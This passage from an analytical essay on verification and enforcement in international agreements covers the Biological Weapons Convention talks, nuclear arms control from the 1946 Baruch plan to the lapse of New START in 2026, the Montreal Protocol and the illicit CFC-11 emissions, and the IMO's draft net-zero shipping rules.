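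In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to recommend improvements on seven subjects, including compliance and verification. The group held its ninth session in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports some progress on a system for reviewing new science and technology. Delegates still disagreed about trade in biological materials and equipment. Some wanted easier access for peaceful use, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse sales that could help a weapons programme.

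The working group's penultimate session ended with only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group had five negotiating days left, in December, to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an inspection system.

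## Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body take over every stage of atomic energy that could lead to a bomb. The plan failed within the year. Governments have since agreed on narrower limits, all of which leave the bombs and the factories under national control. The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. By January 2025 it had fallen to 12,241, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count reported in *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026).

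### An authority that would own the mines

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of its science. Their report, which the government published in March, started from the fact that the same materials and plants can serve both civilian and military purposes. A reactor built for electricity also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb.

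The consultants rejected a simple ban enforced by inspectors. If each nation ran its own plants, inspectors would have to judge the owners' intentions, and rival governments would suspect the owners of planning to build weapons. They also doubted that good scientists would want a job checking other people's work.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. It would control uranium and thorium mines, run the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations could keep the safer work, such as running small research reactors and making medical isotopes. Any national uranium mine would break the agreement, so inspectors would not have to determine what it was for.

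The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so if one government seized the plants on its soil, its rivals could seize those on theirs. In the first section's model, dividing the work shortens the time before others discover a breach, and spreading the plants reduces the gain from committing one. Spreading the plants also addresses the model's worst omission, the possibility that a cheat keeps its lead.

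The scheme's consultants hoped to "denature" the fuel for civilian power stations so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it, but other scientists soon warned that this protection was weaker than it sounded.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the authority but added swift and certain punishment for any country that broke the rules, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. Acheson thought this addition worthless because punishing a great power would mean war, and a voting rule would not make anyone more willing to fight one.

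The Soviet Union relied on the veto because the Americans and their friends could outvote it on almost anything. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would first open its territory to surveys and inspectors, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end of a series of stages. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic bombs and would destroy its existing ones within three months, with arrangements for checking to come later.

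The first section's formula left out the payoff to a side that holds back while its rival races. That payoff was the whole difficulty in 1946. Call it S, and let q be the chance, in the eyes of the side that must move first, that the other will keep its word. Moving first pays only if

q ≥ (P − S)/(R − S).

If each side values mutual cooperation at 3 (R), mutual defection at 1 (P) and being betrayed at 0 (S), the first mover needs to believe there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other side will cooperate too. If betrayal would be a disaster, with S at −5, it needs to be at least 75 per cent sure. Neither the US nor the Soviet government trusted the other nearly that much. Less than three weeks after Baruch presented the US plan for international control of atomic energy, the US exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini, in the Pacific.

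Soviet espionage made a bargain harder to reach. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which strengthened the Americans who wanted to share nothing. Stalin also already had much of what the Americans might have offered to share. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet engineers copied it for their first test in August 1949. Stalin's crash programme had been running for almost a year when Baruch spoke.

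At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was useless without the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, some of which propose reviving the authority's design for AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In another, Zaidi and Allan Dafoe also blame the plan's failure on secrecy, domestic politics and concerns about sovereignty.

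Better diplomacy might have resolved the dispute over the veto, but probably not the problem of who would disarm first. Stalin wanted a bomb, and the United States would not give up its own based only on a promise. Zaidi and Dafoe still treat the episode as a rare moment when people in power seriously considered surrendering a monopoly.

### Tests move underground

Later agreements each took on a smaller part of the competition. The main ones were these:

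| Agreement | What it limits | How the parties check | What it leaves free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Their own detectors | Underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The number of nuclear-armed states | International inspectors | Five existing arsenals |
| US-Soviet agreements, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defence | Satellites | Warheads on each missile |
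| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site | Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range weapons | Inspectors and exchanges of data | Stored warheads and short-range weapons |

By the late 1950s, radioactive fallout from bomb tests was turning up in milk and in children's teeth. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. Underground explosions can look like small earthquakes, so the Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites. The Soviet government, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered three at most.

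In a 1963 treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Each could detect the banned tests from outside the others' borders. Fallout declined sharply, although France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The development of new warheads hardly slowed, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

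A second treaty, in 1974, limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, arguments about Soviet cheating held it up in the US Senate into the Reagan years. These arguments arose partly because American analysts tended to overestimate Soviet explosions, since shock waves travel better through the rock under the main Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure a test at the test site, and the treaty took effect two years later.

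### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. Every other country that joined promised never to acquire any. In return, these countries got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers could agree on this only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear-armed countries small.

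The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards to check that governments keep the promise. A government declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then weigh and sample it, compare the results with the declaration, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb before anyone could turn it into a weapon. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

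An audit of declared material can't find what a government never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme while passing its regular inspections. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, but only in countries that choose to accept it.

The NPT also leaves dangerous work under national control, which Lilienthal's consultants had warned against. A member may enrich uranium for power stations and so come close to building a bomb without openly breaking a rule. It may then leave the treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon three years later.

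### Counting silos and missing the warheads

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union made two agreements. One limited each side's defences against ballistic missiles to two sites with 100 interceptors each, later reduced to one site. The reasoning was that each side would build more missiles if it feared the other's defences could stop them. The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites used to verify compliance.

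The negotiators limited silos and submarines because satellites could count them, but satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried. The United States had begun in 1970 to deploy missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. During the 1970s the number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled and the Soviet number roughly tripled, while the launcher freeze held. The two countries had shifted their competition to weapons the agreement did not limit, as naval powers had done with cruisers in the 1920s.

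Putting more warheads on each missile also made striking first more attractive. A missile with one warhead can destroy at most one enemy missile in its silo, so an attacker gains nothing by the exchange. A missile with ten warheads, two aimed at each silo, can destroy five. The difficulty of verification and the American lead were both obstacles to a ban on multiple warheads. In 1970 each side offered a ban on terms it could expect the other to refuse. Henry Kissinger, who ran the American negotiations, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads.

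### Inspectors at the factory gate

In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *Scrap nukes before our luck runs out* (2026), an opinion column, attributes the failure partly to Reagan's refusal to limit his planned missile defences. The next year the two leaders settled for a treaty abolishing one class of weapon, ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

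In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Gorbachev accepted inspections that his predecessors had refused for forty years. American inspectors watched the Soviets blow up, crush and burn missiles, and could visit other declared sites at short notice. They also lived for thirteen years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, because it still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one. Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant in Utah. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. The United States left the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

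Larger reductions followed. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) describes four treaties. START I, signed in 1991, cut long-range arsenals and lasted until 2009. START II would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never took effect. Russia abandoned it in 2002, just after the United States left the agreement on missile defence. A short treaty with weaker checks came into force in 2003. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year.

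The fall from 70,000 warheads had causes other than treaties. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, before any treaty limited numbers, and then shrank as the army and air force dropped weapons they no longer wanted. In the autumn of 1991, George Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspectors. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason for having so many warheads. The treaties probably made the cuts larger and harder to reverse, because each side could see what the other was destroying.

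### Why nobody has used one since 1945

Deterrence is the usual explanation for why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. A government that expects nuclear retaliation has little to gain from striking first, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly. But deterrence explains less about wars against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, although both failed to win with conventional weapons.

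Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo restrained American leaders in such wars. On this view, using the bomb became something a civilised government does not do, whatever the military case for it. Other countries seem to have counted on this restraint. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it was widely believed to have the bomb, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982.

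The public may be less reluctant than leaders to use nuclear weapons. In a survey published in 2017 by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about six in ten Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that saved 20,000 American soldiers but killed two million Iranian civilians. Survey respondents do not bear a president's responsibility, but the result is more consistent with restraint being a habit among leaders than a deep popular taboo. Leaders also had practical reasons for restraint in Vietnam. There were few good targets in the jungle, and a strike would have alarmed allies and encouraged other countries to build bombs.

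Luck may partly explain why nuclear war has been avoided. The Korea Times quotes Robert McNamara, defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, as saying "We lucked out." He learned only decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons when his advisers were discussing an invasion.

There has been no nuclear war since 1949, when a second country got the bomb. This is good evidence against a very high yearly risk, but we can't tell from it whether the system is safe or is fairly dangerous and has been lucky. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through those 77 years without one would be 46 per cent. At 2 per cent a year it would be 21 per cent, and at 5 per cent only 2 per cent.

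### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up those they inherited from the Soviet Union. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban by describing what might happen without one, so his figure was more of a warning than a forecast, but few people in 1963 would have expected the number to be as low as nine today.

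American allies had less need for a bomb because the United States promised to defend them, and they risked losing that protection if they built one. South Korea and Taiwan gave up secret programmes under American pressure. The Soviet Union kept its allies in Eastern Europe from building nuclear weapons. Pressure worked less well when a great power had other priorities. In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm rebels in Afghanistan, so it did little to stop Pakistan's nuclear programme.

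The treaty's own effect is hard to measure because countries that didn't want a bomb joined readily, while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. Similarly, countries that had already banned white phosphorus signed the match convention. Security guarantees can't fully explain restraint either, since Sweden dropped its plans in the 1960s without a formal alliance to protect it. The treaty probably helped most with undecided countries. It assured them that their neighbours were not secretly building bombs, and its inspections made a secret programme slower and more expensive. Guarantees and pressure explain more about the countries that had already started work.

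### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not accept the offer. He called the treaty a "bad deal" and asked for a new one that included China.

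The United States argues that China should be included in nuclear arms control because its arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection of 1,500 by 2035 and consider two-country treaties inadequate. China replies that its arsenal is still far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Russia wants Britain and France included as well, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

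Even the arithmetic of arms limits is harder with three countries than with two. If the United States demanded as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia demanded as many as the United States, Britain and France together, no set of numbers could meet both demands. A fixed ratio like the one in the 1922 naval treaty would avoid this, but China would have to accept a smaller share than the United States and Russia, as Japan accepted a smaller share than the United States and Britain in that treaty.

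In February the Kremlin said that Russia and the United States both wanted arms control talks soon. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. At the end of September Putin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). By October the American government was also pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*).

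Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for the dialogue and agreed to no cuts. Putin conceded that nobody would be forced to comply.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests more modest steps. The United States, Russia and China could warn one another before missile launches, as Russia already does with each of the other two. They could also adopt a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. China is unlikely to reach that number, so it might accept the limit, but the limit would also do little to restrain it.

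The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are deployed, according to estimates reported by Fox News. The deployed number exceeds New START's limit of 1,550 because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Many of their missiles carry fewer warheads than they can hold, so either country could add hundreds from storage without building new missiles, and the other no longer has inspectors who could check.

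### The NPT conference and the testing dispute

The NPT's members review the treaty about every five years. The 2026 conference, which ended on 22 May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a main cause was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

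Negotiators had already weakened the draft in search of agreement. According to Geo News, the cuts included concern about North Korea's programme and a call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on replacing New START. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) points out that a single regional dispute also prevented agreement at each of the 2015 and 2022 conferences, and argues that such meetings should not focus on regional issues.

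The treaty remains in force whether or not a conference agrees on a text. A greater threat is that inspectors cannot do their work in Iran. The country has enriched uranium to near weapons grade and has kept the IAEA out of the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Other governments may conclude that opening their plants to inspectors does not protect them from attack.

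The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has 188 signatures but is not in force because it still needs ratification by nine specific states, including the United States. Governments have mostly observed it anyway, and North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein's *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) found the order unclear, because another department tests warheads and Trump might have meant missile tests. In early 2026 his government accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the seismic data as inconclusive, so China's neighbours and rivals can't use it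 to confirm the accusation. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would allow inspectors to visit such a site at short notice, but only once it is in force.

A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The United States recently imitated this with ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn what signals to look for (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). A very small test is hard to detect, but a country learns less from it than from a large one, so the gain from cheating is modest. Open testing would hurt the United States more, because it has carried out over half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions, and specialists in *Experts* (Losey 2025) expect other countries to use a new round of tests to catch up. Russia's foreign ministry repeated in September 2026 that it would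 respond to any American test (Shorouk News, *موسكو تتوعد بإجراءات مضادة مناسبة*).

### What the limits steered

Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, moved tests underground and then mostly stopped them, and cut the number of warheads by more than four-fifths. They had much less influence on how well the remaining weapons work.

Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half its warheads would land. For American land-based missiles this fell from more than a kilometre in the early 1960s to about a hundred metres by the late 1980s. A common formula for a warhead's power against a buried target such as a silo is

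K = Y^(2/3)/C²,

where Y is the explosive yield and C is that radius. Halving C multiplies K by four, and a designer who wanted the same gain from a bigger explosion would need eight times the yield. A smaller arsenal can therefore threaten more silos than a larger, less accurate one.

Delivery systems also kept changing. The 1987 treaty removed one class of missile, but the navies and air forces of both countries continued to build cruise missiles of similar range. Russia has since developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which New START limited.

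Dafoe's theory would attribute the improvement in missile accuracy to military competition, since a more accurate missile is plainly an advantage. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie instead traced it to particular laboratories and to rivalry between the US Air Force and Navy. Governments could have slowed the work by limiting flight tests, which designers need to improve guidance. Radar and satellites can follow a missile test from far away, so cheating would have been difficult. The superpowers never agreed on a strict limit, mainly because both wanted more accurate missiles.

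## The ozone treaty and the carbon rules for shipping

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led chemical companies around the world to stop making a widely used family of gases and invest heavily in replacements. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty. Governments have since tried something similar with ship fuel through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. Its members approved draft rules in April 2025 but have twice put off adopting them.

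### How a stable gas destroys ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Chemists at General Motors developed them in the 1920s as a cheap, nonpoisonous refrigerant. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they stay in the atmosphere for decades. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

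In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen to them. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the atom unchanged, so it can repeat the process and destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

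When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, they knew that a large hole in the ozone layer opened over Antarctica each spring, but scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine from industry was the cause. Aircraft measurements soon provided strong evidence that it was.

### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont, an American company, had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious danger, but it lobbied against regulation in the meantime. Its lobbying failed to prevent the first American restrictions, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) describe in *There's Money in the Air*. Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its spray cans in 1975, other consumer companies followed, and the American government then banned most aerosol uses. European governments rejected this approach, so their producers kept their aerosol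 business. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market and had too many factories for what remained. The price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, did not rise for more than a decade.

The pressure eased in the early 1980s, when new studies predicted less damage to the ozone layer and the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules. It returned after British scientists reported the Antarctic hole in 1985. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had also sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to act on CFCs. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the EPA settled by agreeing to decide on domestic production. American companies now might face strict rules that would not apply to their foreign competitors.

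In the summer of 1986, two DuPont scientists calculated that the expected growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. That September the company publicly supported international limits. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

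DuPont's managers said they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe accept that the science mattered but think profit mattered more. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with thin margins, while the replacements would be hard to make and would sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs were still for sale. A treaty could take CFCs off the market, which no single company could do.

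DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s, according to the chronology in Smith (1998), *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*. This rules out another common explanation, that DuPont backed a ban because its patents were running out.

### Scheduled cuts and easy amendment

The first version of the protocol only required developed countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then cut it to half the 1986 level by 1999. Rabe (2026) points out that the treaty set timetables without prescribing a replacement, which encouraged companies to look for several.

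The protocol's most unusual feature is the procedure for tightening those timetables. In most treaties, a new obligation binds only the countries that ratify it. Under the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds of the members can vote to speed up cuts in a chemical that the treaty already covers, provided they include majorities of both developed and developing countries. The decision binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, is astonished that scholars have written so little about this procedure. By 1992 members had used it to replace the required halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out in developed countries by 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which countries must ratify.

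Panels of experts, many of them from the industries concerned, advise the members on which uses they can give up and how soon. These industry ties could have weakened the advice, but some of the experts took the treaty's methods back to their employers. For example, oil and gas representatives who had studied alternatives to halons, the ozone-destroying gases in fire extinguishers, changed how their companies fought fires.

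Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer, and many cared more about cheap refrigerators than about protecting it. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person got ten extra years to make each cut. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Much of the money bought equipment and chemicals from companies in rich countries, which gave those companies another reason to support the treaty.

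### When joining begins to pay

Each country would have preferred to keep using cheap CFCs while the others protected the ozone layer. Members also risked losing production to countries outside the treaty, a problem economists call leakage. The protocol therefore limits both production and consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. It also bans trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them.

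In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) sees this trade ban as the main reason countries joined and complied. To see how the ban works, suppose ten identical countries each earn 1 from trading the relevant goods with each of the others. A country that joins pays 3 to switch chemicals, and its switch gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1.

Without a trade ban, a country loses 2 by joining, whatever the others do. Nobody joins, although if all ten did, each would gain 10 and pay only 3. Now suppose that members refuse to trade with non-members, and that k other countries have already joined. A country that joins can trade with those k, while one that stays out can trade with the other 9 − k. The net gain from joining is

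k − (9 − k) − 2 = 2k − 11.

| Other countries already in | Gain from joining, no trade ban | Gain from joining, with trade ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2 | −11 |
| 3 | −2 | −5 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 |
| 6 | −2 | 1 |
| 9 | −2 | 7 |

Once six others have joined, the seventh does better by joining, and so does everyone after it. But the ban makes joining even less attractive to the first few, so such a treaty needs enough members at the start. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The 46 countries that first ratified it included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

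The threat also has to be believable, because members lose trade too when they shut a country out. Barrett argues that this threat was believable because a ban would protect members from leakage. They never had to impose the ban.

The negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the gas. Experts judged this impractical because customs officers could not tell how such goods had been made, much as they could not tell which cotton a child had spun. A tariff based on the carbon emitted in making a product has the same difficulty, and Barrett doubts that the Montreal approach would work for greenhouse gases in general.

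He contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions for only five years at a time. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent. But before agreeing to a limit for that period, the country could demand a generous one, so the penalty had little effect.

### The phase-out and the missing CFC-11

Developed countries stopped producing CFCs for ordinary domestic use by the end of 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment estimated that members had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and Barrett cites a calculation that by 2007 the ozone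 treaty had cut greenhouse emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to.

Industry shifted to other harmful chemicals. The first replacements included HCFCs, which damage ozone, though less than CFCs do, and HFCs, which don't damage it but strongly warm the climate. Members added HCFCs to the treaty in 1992 and HFCs in 2016. A ban on CFCs alone would have left both unregulated, much as the Washington naval treaty did not limit the number of cruisers.

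CFC smuggling was a serious problem in the 1990s. US taxes had tripled the price of many CFCs, while factories in developing countries could still legally make them. DeSombre reports that in some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of smuggled goods. The main buyers were garages refilling old car air conditioners, because converting one to a new refrigerant cost $200 to $800. She expected the trade to fade as the old cars wore out.

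After 2010, nobody was supposed to be making CFC-11, a gas used mainly to blow insulating foam. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked some, but as those leaks dwindled, the gas's concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues, using the American government's network of air-monitoring stations, reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They inferred that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and that somebody was probably making the gas again.

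The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* summarises early reporting that traced illicit production to China. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues confirmed part of this using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from the Chinese mainland. They ran weather models backwards and traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of extra emissions, roughly half the global increase, to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei. They could not say where the rest came from because few other industrial regions had a station downwind.

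Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China also fell.

Other countries could detect the breach without entering Chinese territory, because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and has no natural source. They still took about five years to notice it. The extra emissions were less than a twentieth of the late-1980s peak, so they probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. The breach seems to have come from small factories saving money, and their government had little to gain by protecting them.

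### Whether the case was easy

Many scholars think the Montreal Protocol succeeded because the problem was unusually simple. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists reasonable substitutes among the favourable conditions, and benefits large enough to justify some countries acting alone. Barrett accepts much of this. Ozone loss threatened every country, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements.

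DeSombre disputes the point about substitutes. DuPont stopped looking for them at the beginning of the 1980s and started again only in 1986, during the negotiations. That year the industry's lobby group said that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. She finds no sign that the companies were secretly working on them.

Pielke argues in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that early progress on substitutes for CFCs came before regulation and made it politically easier. DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980.

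Both accounts fit the evidence if we distinguish known compounds from products for sale. By the late 1970s DuPont's chemists had identified several candidate substitutes but judged them all too toxic or too expensive. The industry lacked full safety testing, factories and customers who had to buy the substitutes, all of which came with the treaty. Rival producers began testing the new compounds jointly, and in 1988 companies announced competitively priced substitutes for electronics and food packaging. Car makers later chose HFC-134a for air conditioners.

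The treaty also led to changes that the chemical companies had not planned. DuPont hoped to sell electronics firms a new solvent, but many of them switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their process so that circuit boards needed no cleaning.

The case therefore looks easier now than it did in 1987, partly because the treaty made it easier. But it had one advantage from the start, which was that CFCs made up such a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner that even a replacement at ten times the price would barely affect what the customer paid.

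### The IMO's Net-Zero Framework

Shipping produces 2 to 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of cutting annual emissions from international shipping by at least 20 per cent by 2030 and 70 per cent by 2040, compared with 2008. The Net-Zero Framework would make ships contribute to that goal. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that the framework would cover ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which account for over 85 per cent of the industry's emissions.

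The draft approved in April 2025 sets two limits on the greenhouse gases a ship emits per unit of energy, counting emissions from both producing and burning the fuel. In 2028 the stricter limit would be 17 per cent below the 2008 average and the looser one 4 per cent below. Ships would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. Both limits would tighten every year. A fund would use the money to reward ships that use very clean fuel and to help poorer countries.

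For a ship still at the 2008 average, the charge in 2028 would be about $105 per tonne of fuel oil. That is about an eighth of the fuel's average price across 20 ports, which Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) lists as roughly $825. The charge would rise to about $475 per tonne by 2035 if the rates stayed the same and the limits were 43 and 30 per cent below the 2008 average.

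The framework is an amendment to MARPOL, the IMO's long-standing treaty on pollution from ships. MARPOL already has a strong means of enforcement, because countries can refuse port entry to ships that don't meet its standards, whatever flag they fly. Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz (2024), in *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, name MARPOL alongside the Montreal Protocol as a treaty that works, and recommend similar treaties for other single industries. As more ports required safer tankers, owners had more reason to buy them, and over 99 per cent of oil shipped by sea now travels in vessels that meet the rules.

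### Two postponements

In April 2025, 63 countries voted for the draft and 16 against. The United States had walked out of the talks. The vote on formal adoption, which needed a two-thirds majority, was due in October. A week before that vote, the American government threatened supporters with port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews and sanctions on officials. President Trump wrote that his country would not stand for a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping".

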